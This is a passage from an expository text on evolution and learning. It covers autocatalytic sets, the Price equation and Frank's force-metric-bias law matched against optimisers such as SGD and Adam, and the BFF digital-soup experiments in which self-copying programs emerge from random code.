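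### Molecules that make one another

Kauffman also looked for this kind of order in chemistry, where it might have existed before genes. An autocatalytic set is a group of molecules that make one another. Each reaction that produces a member is sped up by at least one member, and the group can build all its members from simple ingredients in its surroundings.

Suppose two molecules, *a* and *b*, can join in either order. The molecule *ab* speeds up the reaction that makes *ba*, and *ba* speeds up the reaction that makes *ab*. Together they turn a supply of *a* and *b* into more *ab* and *ba*, although neither copies itself.

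Autocatalytic sets matter for the origin of life because modern cells need enzymes to copy their DNA and DNA to make their enzymes, so it is hard to see how either could have come first. In an autocatalytic set, no molecule has to come first, because only the group as a whole reproduces.

Kauffman argued that these sets become likely once a mixture contains enough kinds of molecule. Suppose each molecule has a one-in-a-million chance of speeding up any given reaction. Chains of up to 9 units, built from two kinds of unit, come in 1,022 varieties, so only about one reaction in a thousand has a catalyst. Chains of up to 19 units come in about 1.05 million varieties, so the average reaction has about one. At around this point the catalysed reactions start to link into a web that can sustain itself.

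The conclusion depends heavily on the chance of catalysis, which nobody knows for the early Earth. Chemists have made small autocatalytic sets from RNA and from short proteins, but they started with molecules prepared for the purpose. If larger sets can form unaided, they would be a good candidate for the metabolism that, in Freeman Dyson's hypothesis, came before replicating molecules. A droplet containing such a set could grow and split, and both halves would continue the same chemistry. Researchers still disagree about whether such droplets could pass on enough differences for natural selection to improve them.

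### Selection that resembles learning

Once selection does begin, it can change a network's attractors. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), the evolutionary theorists Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued that it does so in much the way that learning changes a brain. They had in mind Hebbian learning, after the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, in which the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when both are active together. If *x* is +1 for an active cell and −1 for an inactive one, the rule for the connection between cells *i* and *j* is

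change in weight = learning rate × *xᵢ* × *xⱼ*.

The weight rises when the two cells agree and falls when they differ.

If the cells are instead genes, the weight measures how strongly one gene switches another on. When organisms do best with genes 1 and 2 both on, selection tends to keep mutations that make gene 1 switch gene 2 on more strongly, because they bring the organism slightly closer to that state. When organisms do best with gene 1 on and gene 2 off, selection tends to keep mutations that lower the weight. In both cases the weight moves in the direction that Hebb's rule gives, though nothing in the organism applies the rule.

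The result is a kind of memory. For example, selection may have long favoured the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) in four genes, so that weights of +1 now link genes with the same value and weights of −1 link genes with different values. An embryo starts with gene 2 wrongly off, at (+1, −1, −1, −1). Gene 2 multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results: (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3. The total is positive, so gene 2 switches on. The totals for the other three genes are 1, −1 and −1, so they stay as they are. The network has returned to the favoured pattern, which is now an attractor.

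Watson and other colleagues had already simulated larger gene networks in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"* (2014). They selected the networks for several patterns at different times. The evolved networks could later produce more than one of those patterns and complete a pattern from a partial or damaged start. Some also produced new combinations of features that had been useful separately. This helps explain how past selection could make future adaptation easier without foresight. Past selection helps only if later environments resemble earlier ones in some way, as is also true of training a neural network. The equations are parallel, but gene networks evolve through selection among organisms rather than through changes within a single brain.

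### Whether organisms are machines

Ashby's homeostat could find a new stable setting but could not repair a broken magnet, whereas an organism continually makes and replaces its own parts. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this process autopoiesis, or self-making. A cell's chemistry produces the membrane that encloses it and would stop without that membrane. A computer's order depends on people who build it, supply it with power and replace its failed components.

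Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, argues that machines are extrinsically purposive (they serve the ends of a maker or user), while organisms are intrinsically purposive (they act to maintain themselves). He quotes an earlier critic's remark that the homeostat tries its 390,625 combinations only because "that is what Ashby wanted of it." Unlike a thermostat, which still exists when switched off, an organism falls apart when it stops working.

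Nicholson also argues that an organism as a whole shapes its parts. He cites experiments from the 1940s on newt embryos with extra sets of chromosomes, which made their cells larger. In cross-section, the wall of a kidney duct had five to eight cells in an embryo with one set of chromosomes and one to three in an embryo with five sets. The duct was the same overall size in both, whereas doubling the size of every brick in a house would make the house bigger.

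He accepts that biologists have learned a great deal by treating organisms as machines. He thinks this works because they usually study one part at a time, and the parts of an organism do resemble machines in that something else maintains them and they serve the ends of the whole. He would count a cell that maintained itself as an organism even if biologists had built it from scratch.

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, applies a similar distinction to AI. He describes organisms as autocatalytic systems that capture energy to maintain themselves, and current AI systems as pursuing goals that people assign. He regards machines that could seek energy and reproduce as a danger even if they were not intelligent. He also contrasts bacteria with viruses, which are inert outside a cell. Viruses weaken any objection to machine evolution based on this distinction, because they evolve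 rapidly without maintaining themselves. Lewontin's three conditions do not include self-maintenance. Nicholson's argument is a good reason to deny that a computer is alive, but a much weaker reason to deny that programs can evolve.

In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, Bongard and Levin (2021) reply that critics have an outdated idea of a machine. Evolutionary algorithms now produce robots that nobody designed in detail. Engineers cannot explain a large neural network by inspecting its connections one at a time, and some printers can make most of their own parts. Bongard and Levin would define a machine as a system that extends an agent's ability to change the world and that people can control through rational principles. They count domesticated animals as machines under this definition.

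Much of Bongard and Levin's argument misses Nicholson's main point, which is about what maintains a system and whose ends it serves, not how it originated or how predictable it is. Their own definition of a machine still includes an agent whom the machine serves. And if a cow counts as a machine, calling organisms machines is less informative than it seemed. Their best example is their own work with frog cells. An evolutionary algorithm searched for shapes that would move quickly in a simulation, and the researchers built the fastest from living skin and heart cells. The cells maintain themselves, but people chose the goal, so these constructions don't fit neatly into either of Nicholson's categories. Bongard and Levin concede that organisms differ from most machines in one way for now, because an organism's cells, tissues and organs each pursue their own goals and adjust when conditions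 change, while the parts of most machines do not.

In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, Levin and Watson reject both the view of organisms as mindless mechanisms and the sharp division between machines and minds. They propose that some form of problem-solving exists at every level of life. Bongard and Levin support a similar view partly with evidence from flatworms, which regrow lost parts. When researchers altered the pattern of voltages across a worm's cells, it permanently regrew two heads, although its genes were unchanged. This result does not clearly require cognition, because the same genes may support at least two attractors, and the researchers may have moved the worm from one to the other.

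## Natural selection and machine learning in one equation

Watson and Szathmáry matched selection on gene networks with one rule of learning. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank proposes a law that he intends to cover far more of both selection and learning. He derives it from the Price equation, which the American geneticist George Price published in 1970.

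### The Price equation step by step

Suppose a population contains several types. Let *qᵢ* be the share of the population that belongs to type *i*, and let *θᵢ* be that type's value for some trait, such as height. The average trait is the sum of *qᵢθᵢ* over all the types. A generation later, the descendants of type *i* make up a share *q′ᵢ* and have an average trait value of *θ′ᵢ*. With Δ for "change in" and Σ for "add up over all types", the change in the average is

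Δθ̄ = Σ *q′ᵢθ′ᵢ* − Σ *qᵢθᵢ*.

Adding and subtracting Σ *q′ᵢθᵢ* splits this into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Σ (*q′ᵢ* − *qᵢ*)*θᵢ* + Σ *q′ᵢ*(*θ′ᵢ* − *θᵢ*).

In the first part the shares change and the trait values stay fixed. In the second, the trait values change between parents and offspring.

Now let *wᵢ* = *q′ᵢ*/*qᵢ*, the relative fitness of type *i*. Its average over the population is always 1, because the new shares must add up to 1. The first part becomes Σ *qᵢ*(*wᵢ* − 1)*θᵢ*, which is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive when types with high trait values grow faster than average. The second part becomes the average of *wᵢ*Δ*θᵢ* over the original population, which mathematicians write with an E. The result is the Price equation:

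Δθ̄ = Cov(*w*, *θ*) + E(*w* Δ*θ*).

For example, a population might be split equally between two types. Members of the first have a trait value of 0 and leave one offspring each, while members of the second have a trait value of 1 and leave three. The average is two offspring, so the relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, and the types' shares of the next generation are 0.25 and 0.75. If offspring inherit their parents' trait values, the average trait value rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

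The covariance gives the same answer. Each type contributes its share times its deviation from average fitness times its deviation from the average trait, so the total is 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This also equals the variance of the trait, 0.25, times the slope of fitness on the trait, which is 1 because fitness rises by 1 as the trait goes from 0 to 1. The change that selection makes is therefore variance times slope.

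The second term matters when offspring differ from their parents on average. If the offspring of the second type had a trait value of 0.9, the term would be 0.5 × 1.5 × (−0.1) = −0.075, and the average would rise by 0.175 instead of 0.25. If they had a value of two-thirds, the two terms would cancel, as they do in Godfrey-Smith's population of tall parents with slightly shorter children.

### The match with Bayes' rule

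The rule that produced the new shares is the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection. Harper and Safyan (2020), in *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*, give it in two forms. In the form with separate generations,

new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness.

In the continuous form, a type's share grows at a rate equal to that share times the difference between the type's fitness and the average fitness.

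Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a person's beliefs, has the same form as the first version:

new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ average likelihood.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Suppose a doctor thinks two diseases are equally probable, and a symptom occurs in 20% of patients with the first and 60% of patients with the second. The average likelihood is 0.4, so the relative likelihoods are 0.5 and 1.5. After seeing the symptom, the doctor should give the diseases probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The two types in the example above have the same new shares, because the likelihoods are also in the ratio 1 to 3.

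The match is exact, but it covers only the updating step. A hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, just as a type with no members stays absent. Because neither rule can add a new candidate, the match leaves out mutation. Fitness can also depend on how common each type is, whereas the likelihood of a symptom given a disease does not depend on how many doctors already favour that diagnosis.

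### Fisher's theorem and Lande's equation

The British statistician Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. A version of it follows from the Price equation if the trait is fitness itself, because the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance. In the example, fitness has a variance of 0.25. With the new shares, average fitness is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.25, which is 0.25 higher than before. Selection therefore raises average fitness by an amount equal to the variance in fitness. (Fisher's own theorem concerns only the part of the variance that comes from the separate, additive effects of genes.)

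The theorem covers only the change that selection makes by altering the shares, with each type's fitness held fixed. Harper and Safyan discuss a population that plays rock-paper-scissors, in which each type beats one rival and loses to the other. This population obeys the replicator equation but never improves, because every win is another player's loss and the average payoff is always zero. When one type is doing well, selection makes it more common, and the type it beats becomes scarcer. The gain from selection and the loss from the changed population cancel exactly, and in the continuous model the shares cycle forever.

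In the 1970s, the American biologist Russell Lande extended the product of variance and slope to many traits at once. The variance becomes a table of variances and covariances, and the slope becomes a list with one slope for each trait. A trait with no variance can't respond to selection, however steep its slope. Suppose body length and tail length each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Fitness rises with body length at a slope of 0.2 and doesn't depend on tail length. Average body length then rises by 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and average tail length rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 because it covaries with body length.

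### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Frank's law generalises this product:

Δ*θ* = **M** *f* + *b* + *ξ*.

*θ* is a list of numbers, such as the average traits of a population or the weights of a neural network. The force *f* is the slope of performance with respect to each number. The metric **M** rescales the force, so that the same slope produces a larger change in some directions than in others. The bias *b* is any systematic change that doesn't come from the force, and *ξ* is random noise that averages to zero. The term **M***f* comes from the covariance in the Price equation, and *b* comes from that equation's second term. Frank adds the noise separately.

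| Method | Force | Metric | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | slope of fitness on the traits, across the population | variances and covariances of the traits | changes between parents and offspring | chance |
| Newton's method | slope at the current point | inverse of the curvature | none | none |
| Stochastic gradient descent | slope at the current point | a chosen step size | none | error from using a sample of the data |
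| Adam | slope at the current point | step size divided by the typical size of recent slopes | momentum | left out of Frank's match |

The toy network with one weight shows how much the metric matters. With gradient descent and a metric of 0.05, a force of 16 moved the weight by only 0.8, from 1 towards the right answer of 3. Newton's method also uses the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. The curvature in this network is 8, so the metric is 1/8 and the weight moves by 2, reaching the right answer in one step. Newton's method rarely does so well on a real network, because the curvature varies from place to place and takes a lot of computation to find.

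Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from a small random sample of the training data at each step. The estimate takes little computation but is slightly wrong, and the errors can move the network out of a poor solution. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent slopes and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so a weight with a steady slope of 16 and a weight with a steady slope of 0.16 move equally far. The first average also keeps a weight moving in its earlier direction for a while after the slope has disappeared. Frank includes this effect, called momentum, in the bias.

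Some of these correspondences are closer than others. The covariance in a population and the inverse curvature in Newton's method both determine how far a given slope moves each number. Momentum and a change between parents and offspring seem to have little in common, except that neither comes from the current slope.

### From a population to a single network

Frank's derivation starts with a population, but an ordinary network has one set of weights. He applies it to a single network in two ways. First, he observes that the change in the average depends only on the law's metric, force, bias and noise, and not on any further detail about the shares of the different types. The arithmetic is therefore the same whether or not a population supplied those four quantities. Second, he lets the population narrow around its average. The slope of a line fitted across the whole population then approaches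 the slope at a single point, which is what gradient descent uses.

The second argument has a problem, because as the population narrows, its variance goes to zero, and so does variance times slope. For the law to work for a single network, something other than variance has to supply the metric. Frank accepts this, and says that natural processes set the metric in biology, while in an algorithm a person chooses it or chooses how to calculate it. This seems to me the biggest difference between the two cases, though the algebra doesn't show it.

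A population with widely spread traits can also change in ways that the slope at its average doesn't predict. Suppose two-thirds of a population have a trait value *θ* of −1 and one-third have a value of 2, so the average is 0. Let each individual leave 10 − *θ*² offspring, which makes 0 the best value. Individuals in the first group leave nine offspring each and those in the second leave six. The new shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the average falls to −0.25. The slope of offspring number at the original average is zero, so a calculation using only that slope would predict no change. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, derives the correction for such lopsided populations, which is zero when the traits are spread symmetrically. The form of Lande's equation that uses the slope at one point is therefore an approximation, unlike the Price equation.

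Some algorithms, such as CMA-ES, keep a population. CMA-ES scatters trial settings around its current best guess, tests them, and moves the guess towards those that did well. It also adjusts the scatter to search widely in directions where performance changes gradually. Biological selection has no such adjustment and uses up the variance it depends on. In the example with two types, the average trait rises by 0.25 in the first generation, 0.15 in the second and about 0.06 in the third, as the less successful type disappears.

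Grimmer's match between gradient descent and an asexual lineage makes the step in a more biological way. Mutation adds a fixed amount of variance to the lineage in each generation, and this variance acts as the learning rate (the step size in gradient descent). If the lineage spreads out too far, the slope at its centre no longer describes it well. The theorist can then follow a randomly chosen part of it, which has less variance. But the chosen part will usually be off-centre, so the random choice adds noise. For the simplest case, Grimmer proves that

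variance of the noise = variance added by mutation − increase in the learning rate.

Suppose mutation adds 0.01 in each generation. If the learning rate stays the same, the noise must have a variance of 0.01. If the rate falls from 0.05 to 0.04, the variance must be 0.02, and if it rises from 0.05 to 0.06, there must be no noise. The rate can't rise by more than 0.01 per generation, because the variance of the noise can't be negative.

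Adam does not fit the equation because its momentum can move the weights when there is no slope, whereas a lineage without selection moves only by chance. Grimmer's repair makes the momentum depend on the current slope, so momentum strengthens selection in a direction that has worked before but can't replace selection. On a standard test with a narrow, curved ridge, the repaired version still reached the peak, while plain gradient ascent with noise mostly wandered.

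The proof assumes asexual reproduction and a fitness that doesn't depend on how common each type is. It also allows the theorist to divide the population in many ways, each corresponding to a different algorithm. Grimmer regards this freedom as a strength, and it is one for simulation. But because the same population matches many algorithms, a match with a particular one reveals little about the population.

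The two theories define noise differently. In Frank's account of stochastic gradient descent, noise is the error from sampling the data. In Grimmer's, different samples are like different environments that successive generations encounter, and the noise from following part of a lineage is added to this variation.

### What an identity can prove

Frank calls his law a mathematical structure, "not an empirical hypothesis". The Price equation is true of every population because it defines relative fitness as the ratio of the new share to the old one. If a flood happens to drown most of the first type and leaves shares of 0.25 and 0.75, the covariance will be 0.25, as before, even though the trait had nothing to do with who drowned.

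The Price equation also does not predict the next generation. If the two types keep leaving one and three offspring, the average trait will rise from 0.75 to 0.9. If conditions reverse and they leave three and one, it will fall back to 0.5. Both outcomes satisfy the equation, so predicting which will occur requires a further assumption about fitness.

Frank's law fits an even wider range of processes, because the bias can be any systematic change. For example, a faulty training program might move the toy network's weight from 1 to 0.2, away from the right answer. The force is still 16 and the metric can still be 0.05, which gives a push of +0.8. A bias of −1.6 then brings the total change to −0.8. The law fits this program as well as it fits one that improves the network, so its fit to gradient descent is not evidence that gradient descent is a kind of natural selection.

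This objection is correct, but the equation is still useful. A company's accounts balance whether or not it is well run, and they still help people find out where the money went. Frank distinguishes three ways of using the same quantities. The first is to calculate fitness from the old and new shares, which is pure description. The second is to try to infer what caused an observed change in the shares. The third is to predict the new shares from the known fitness of each type, which is how most learning algorithms work. The last two can go wrong, and they need information from outside the equation.

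Writing seemingly unrelated algorithms in the form of this law also makes them easier to compare, because it shows where each one gets its metric. Newton's method measures the curvature at one point, CMA-ES estimates it from many trial settings, and Adam uses the history of its own slopes as a substitute that takes less computation.

### Which algorithm evolution might be running

Vanchurin tries to use the common form to pose a question that experiments could answer. He matches genes to a neural network's weights, and an organism's visible traits to the activity of the network's neurons. He then reads Lande's equation as gradient ascent, in which the population's covariance determines how far each slope moves the population. If that covariance has no particular relation to the random fluctuations in selection, evolution resembles plain stochastic gradient descent. Certain relations between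 the two would make it resemble Adam or natural gradient descent, which measures each step by how much it changes a probability distribution.

Biologists have measured the covariance of genes in some detail. According to Vanchurin, most of the variation lies in roughly a hundred directions, although a genome may be about a billion letters long. Nobody has directly measured the fluctuations, which would require records over many generations and a way to separate steady selection from chance. So it is unknown which learning algorithm, if any, evolution resembles. The framework also assumes that discrete genes can be treated as points in a smooth space, and that in suitable coordinates the population spreads equally in every direction.

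Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm*, ask how well evolution learns. They use the Moran model, which keeps a population the same size by pairing each birth with a death. Fitter types are more likely to reproduce, but every individual except the newborn is equally likely to die. Their main test uses a population of 1,000 with two types, A and B, where A is twice as fit as B. They treat A's share of the population as evolution's confidence that A is the better type.

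For comparison, a Bayesian learner was given the information that one type was twice as fit as the other, but not which one. At each step it set the population to the mixture whose next change would be most informative, observed one birth and death, and updated its estimate of which type was fitter. Its confidence took about a hundred steps on average to level off, whereas the Moran population took about ten thousand.

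A single step explains most of this gap. Suppose the two types are equally common and A then gains a member. The probability of this is 1/3 if A is fitter and 1/6 if B is, so a Bayesian learner should raise its confidence that A is fitter from 50% to 67%. But A's share of the population rises only from 50% to 50.1%. The population also moves away from the most informative mixtures as A takes over, because selection favours the fitter type whether or not that yields more information.

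These results are consistent with the exact match between Bayes' rule and the replicator equation, in which fitness corresponds to the likelihood and population shares correspond to beliefs. Miller-Dickson and colleagues' learner instead treats births and deaths as evidence about fitness. A population can follow the form of Bayes' rule and still not use most of the evidence that a statistician observing it would use.

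The comparison is somewhat unfair to evolution because ten thousand births in a population of 1,000 amount to only about ten generations, and no natural population can reset its own mixture at every step. The Moran population's confidence also fluctuated much less from run to run. Miller-Dickson and colleagues speculate that these smaller fluctuations could keep a population from settling too early on the wrong type, but they tested only unchanging environments.

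### Methods carried between the fields

A common form is most useful when researchers can use a result from one field to answer a question in another. Grimmer describes two earlier examples. In 2021 Whitelam and colleagues showed that making small random changes to a network's weights, and tending to keep those that help, approximates gradient descent with noise, which helps explain why evolutionary training can perform about as well as backpropagation in some tests. In 2023 Kucharavy and colleagues connected the tendency of gradient descent to settle in broad, flat regions of low error with "survival of the flattest", in which a high mutation rate favours organisms that tolerate mutations over those with the highest fitness.

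Harper and Safyan took momentum in the opposite direction, from machine learning to evolution. They added to the replicator equation a memory of earlier selection that fades with each generation. If *β* is the fraction of the memory that survives each step, the continuous model moves 1/(1 − *β*) times as fast, so a *β* of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. The population still follows the same path to the same end state. With separate generations, too much momentum can keep the population from settling and can break the rock-paper-scissors cycle.

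Harper and Safyan suggest that real populations may have such a memory in culture or in epigenetic marks, which are chemical changes that affect how genes work and can sometimes pass to offspring. Grimmer's objection to momentum applies to organisms that inherit only their genes and mutate blindly, so both could be right about different organisms. We can calculate how much a memory would speed up adaptation, but biologists would have to find out whether any population has one that works this way.

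## How copying begins in random code

The replicator equation only describes how existing types spread, so it can't explain where the first replicator comes from. Early computer experiments mostly didn't address this question either. Barricelli's rules specified how numbers reproduced, and researchers usually started Tierra and Avida with a hand-written self-copying program.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues looked for copying in a digital soup, a population of short programs that run on and overwrite one another. The programs began as random bytes.

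The design adapts Walter Fontana's "Turing gas" of 1990, in which randomly chosen functions act on one another and produce new functions. Fontana's gas often filled with the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. When this function acts on a copy of itself, it produces a third copy. This replication is trivial, and the 2024 team wanted to know whether a replicator more like a working program could arise.

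### The soup and its rules

The soup contains 2¹⁷ = 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and the computer treats ten of these 256 values as instructions. It skips the others, although zero has a role in ending loops. A random program therefore has only 2.5 instructions on average.

The language, BFF, is an extension of Brainfuck, which was designed to be as small as possible. BFF has no input or output, so a program can act only on the memory that holds it. It does this with a read head and a write head, each of which points to one byte. Of the ten instructions, four move the heads left or right. Two add one to or subtract one from the byte at the read head, and two copy a byte between the heads, one in each direction. The last two mark the start and end of a loop, which repeats until the program reaches the loop's end with the read head on a zero.

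In each round, or epoch, the computer does the following with random pairs of programs:

1. It joins the two programs end to end, making one program of 128 bytes.
2. It puts both heads on the first byte and runs the joined program from there. The run stops after 8,192 steps, or earlier if a loop marker has no partner.
3. It cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup, whether or not they have changed.

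In the standard version, the computer also changes bytes at random, at a rate of 0.024%. It never scores, makes or removes programs, so a program can reproduce only by writing itself over its partner.

### One copier at work

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues extracted a self-copying program from one of their runs and tidied it up. It starts with eight instructions:

| Byte | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | start of outer loop |
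| 2 | start of inner loop |
| 3 | move the write head one place left |
| 4 | copy the byte at the read head to the write head |
| 5 | move the read head one place right |
| 6 | end of inner loop |
| 7 | subtract one from the byte at the read head |
| 8 | end of outer loop |

The next 48 bytes do nothing. The last eight bytes are the same eight instructions in reverse order, so the program reads the same backwards as forwards.

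Suppose this program comes first in a pair. Both heads start on byte 1. The memory wraps around, so moving the write head left takes it to byte 128, at the far end of the partner. The program copies byte 1 there and moves the read head to byte 2. Byte 2 isn't zero, so the inner loop repeats and copies byte 2 to byte 127. Each pass through the loop takes four steps. At step 256 the program copies byte 64 to byte 65, overwriting the last byte of the partner. The copy is reversed, but it matches the original because the program reads the same both ways. For the rest of the run, the program copies the copy back over the original, which changes nothing.

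Bytes 7 and 8 matter only if the read head lands on a zero, which ends the inner loop. Subtracting one turns the zero into 255, and the outer loop then restarts the copying. In one run the team traced in detail, the first copier appeared at about epoch 2,355 and couldn't handle zeros. A period the team calls "zero-poisoning" followed, and then a new family of copiers took over.

A copier is vulnerable at first. In about half of its meetings it comes second, and the partner's code may destroy it.

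### How compression reveals a takeover

Nobody can find copiers by reading eight million bytes, and many copiers are hard to recognise because they copy only part of a program or put the copy in the wrong place. The team therefore measured the whole soup with a score it calls high-order entropy:

score = information per byte, judged from how common each value is − compressed size per byte.

At the start, all 256 byte values are equally common, so each byte carries 8 bits of information. A compressor can't shorten random data, so the compressed size is also 8 bits per byte and the score is zero. If a copier whose 64 bytes are all different then fills the soup, each byte carries 6 bits judged by frequency alone, because it could be any of 64 values. But the compressor stores the program once and then records that it repeats, which takes almost no space, so the score is close to 6.

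A soup containing only zeros would also compress to almost nothing, but its score would be zero because its bytes carry no information to begin with. The subtraction therefore prevents uniform soups from being counted as evidence of copying.

As a check, the team attached an invisible tag to every byte at the start, and any program that copied a byte also copied its tag. The number of different tags fell slowly from about 8 million to about 3 million in a soup without a takeover, but dropped suddenly in a soup with one, just as the score rose. Both methods detect a copier only after it has spread, and this affected what the experiment could show.

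### What happened in the 2024 runs

Copiers took over in 40% of 1,000 standard runs within 16,000 epochs, in a few cases almost immediately. Takeovers are quick once they start. If the number of copies doubles each epoch, a single copier can fill a soup of 131,072 programs in 17 epochs. In other runs, programs were placed on a grid and could interact only with those up to two places away. Copiers still arose, but they spread outwards as a wave, and different versions competed for space.

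The team ran 1,000 soups under each of three other conditions to find out where the copiers came from:

| Condition | Length in epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Standard, stopped early | 128 | 3 of 1,000 |
| One working copier added at the start | 128 | 22% |
| No mutation, pairs chosen in a fixed pattern | 16,000 | about 50% |

The short runs test whether the copiers were already present in the random bytes. If they had been, copiers should have taken over many soups early, but they took over only three. Some copiers may have died before spreading or needed more than the 128 epochs these runs lasted. When a copier was added to the soup, copiers took over within that time in 22% of soups. If other copiers survive equally often, the three early takeovers suggest that about 14 soups in 1,000 had a copier at or soon after the start, far fewer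 than the 400 that eventually had a takeover.

Copiers arose even in runs without mutation, so random changes aren't necessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. This seems a fair description of what happened in their soups. But programs interacted in all four conditions, so comparing the conditions can't show whether interaction is better at finding copiers than another method.

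Once a copier exists, the soup meets Lewontin's three conditions, although nothing in it rewards any ability except copying. (Another soup, in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), adds mathematical tasks.)

### Languages that make copying easy or hard

The team repeated the experiment in other languages, including Forth, in which programs keep numbers in a stack, adding and removing them at the top. The team's version happened to contain an instruction that could copy itself onto the partner's first byte when the stack was empty. Programs that copied themselves whole soon arose from this one-byte copier and took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs.

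The researchers also tried Forth on a single tape of 65,536 bytes with no boundaries between programs. Their original instruction set produced no copiers, although a handwritten copier filled the tape and persisted. With a different instruction set, effective copiers arose after about a minute, or 180 billion instructions. Many had a long stretch of useless code before the copying code. The useless code took up space but made the computer less likely to start in the middle of the copying code and hit an error.

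The team simulated a grid of 16-byte programs for the Z80, a processor found in many home computers of the 1980s. The first copiers exploited the position of the stack, which starts at the end of memory, so that a program adding numbers to it writes over its partner. Several versions of these copiers often coexisted until others replaced them, using the processor's built-in instruction for copying a block of memory. Nobody designed the Z80's instructions to help programs evolve, so this simulation is a useful check on the results from BFF.

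SUBLEQ was the exception, as no copier arose in billions of executions. Its single instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less, which is enough to carry out any computation. The shortest copier the researchers could write by hand took 60 bytes. They then designed a variant of the language with a 25-byte copier, but still none arose. When they put a handwritten copier into either soup, it often took over quickly, so SUBLEQ copiers can spread even though random code very rarely, if ever, produces one.

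Length probably explains much of this. There are 256²⁵, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of 25 bytes. Many of them might be copiers, so the odds of finding one may be better than 1 in 10⁶⁰, but the number of possible sequences grows 256-fold with each added byte. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think length matters a great deal but isn't the only factor. They have no general theory of which languages allow copying to begin.

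SUBLEQ is also a problem for a broader claim. In *Antikythera's Origins*, a chapter of his book on intelligence, Agüera y Arcas writes that the simulations suggest "life arises spontaneously whenever conditions permit". He thinks this requires little more than an environment that can support computation, some randomness and enough time. SUBLEQ supports computation and its soup was random, so a defender of the claim can say that the researchers didn't wait long enough for copying to begin. But if enough time can mean longer than the age of the universe, the claim is much weaker than it sounds.

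### The 2026 re-examination

Agüera y Arcas had also proposed how copiers arise in the soup. In his account, fragments of code that occasionally produce more code multiply first, then combine into larger fragments that copy better, until one of them copies a whole program. He regards these mergers as symbiogenesis, and as far more important than random mutation in producing anything new. In the run he describes in Nautilus, incomplete copiers were overwriting one another after about 2 million interactions, and a program that copied itself whole appeared at about 5.6 million.

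*PodRocket's Evolution "Doesn't Need" Mutation*, a summary of one of his talks, reports apparently strong evidence for this explanation. When the experimenters blocked long chains of mergers, the soup never transitioned to copying.

In July 2026 the same Google team, including Agüera y Arcas, published a paper that undercuts much of this argument (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They could detect an individual copier in *BFF*, so they no longer had to wait for it to fill the soup.

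The detector runs a program in front of 64 bytes of random noise. It then takes the contents of the second half, puts them in front of new noise, and runs them again, five times in all. It repeats this procedure in several separate chains, then counts how many of the 64 bytes have survived reliably. A program that scores at least 48 counts as a replicator. The threshold is below 64 because a copier may leave a few unimportant bytes uncopied. Knierim and colleagues admit that 48 is somewhat arbitrary, but they found that any threshold from about 20 upwards gave much the same results.

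They then compared the soup with simple random search. The soup needed 2.5 million interactions on average to produce its first replicator. Each interaction can change both programs, so this amounts to testing 5 million programs. For the random search, the computer generated programs without letting them interact and tested each one. One version replaced the whole program every time, and another gave each byte a 1% chance of changing, which is closer to the rate of change in the soup.

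| How the computer chose new bytes | Programs tested, whole program replaced | Programs tested, 1% of bytes changed |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| Values as common as in what the soup writes just before a takeover | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions, half other values | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 990,000 |

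The value 64 helps because a program's bytes can set the starting positions of the heads in this version of BFF. Heads that start 64 bytes apart are at matching positions in the two programs, so bytes are copied to the same positions in the other program.

The 1% search is slower because it keeps testing the same programs. If each byte has a 1% chance of changing, a 64-byte program has about an even chance of staying the same.

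Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search. I think the table supports this, but the fastest random searches used knowledge that the soup didn't have. A person had to know which values were instructions and why 64 would help, which makes these searches a mild form of directed variation. The soup found a replicator about six times sooner than sampling that treats all bytes alike, and far sooner than 1% mutation that does the same.

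In the second row, sampling whole programs with the soup's own mixture of bytes took 1.7 million tests, about a third as many as the soup. This suggests that much of the benefit of interaction comes from making instructions more common. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same mixture did worse than the soup when only 1% of bytes changed at a time. These counts aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results, because the main version of BFF in the new paper moves the read head automatically after each copy, which makes a copier shorter. The team got very similar results with several other versions, though.

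### Blocking mergers

Knierim and colleagues also repeated the test of mergers. They define a merger as the copying of at least two neighbouring bytes that no program has copied together before. A merger can include pieces from earlier mergers, so the history of any piece of code forms a tree. The tree's depth is the number of layers of mergers, and its width is the number of separate pieces that went into the code. Whenever an interaction exceeded a chosen limit, the computer cancelled it and restored both programs.

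A limit as low as two layers or two pieces delayed the first replicator somewhat but didn't prevent it. Even when the team banned copying, so that programs could only raise or lower a byte by one, replicators still appeared, though much more slowly. About 40% of these runs had produced one by 50 million epochs.

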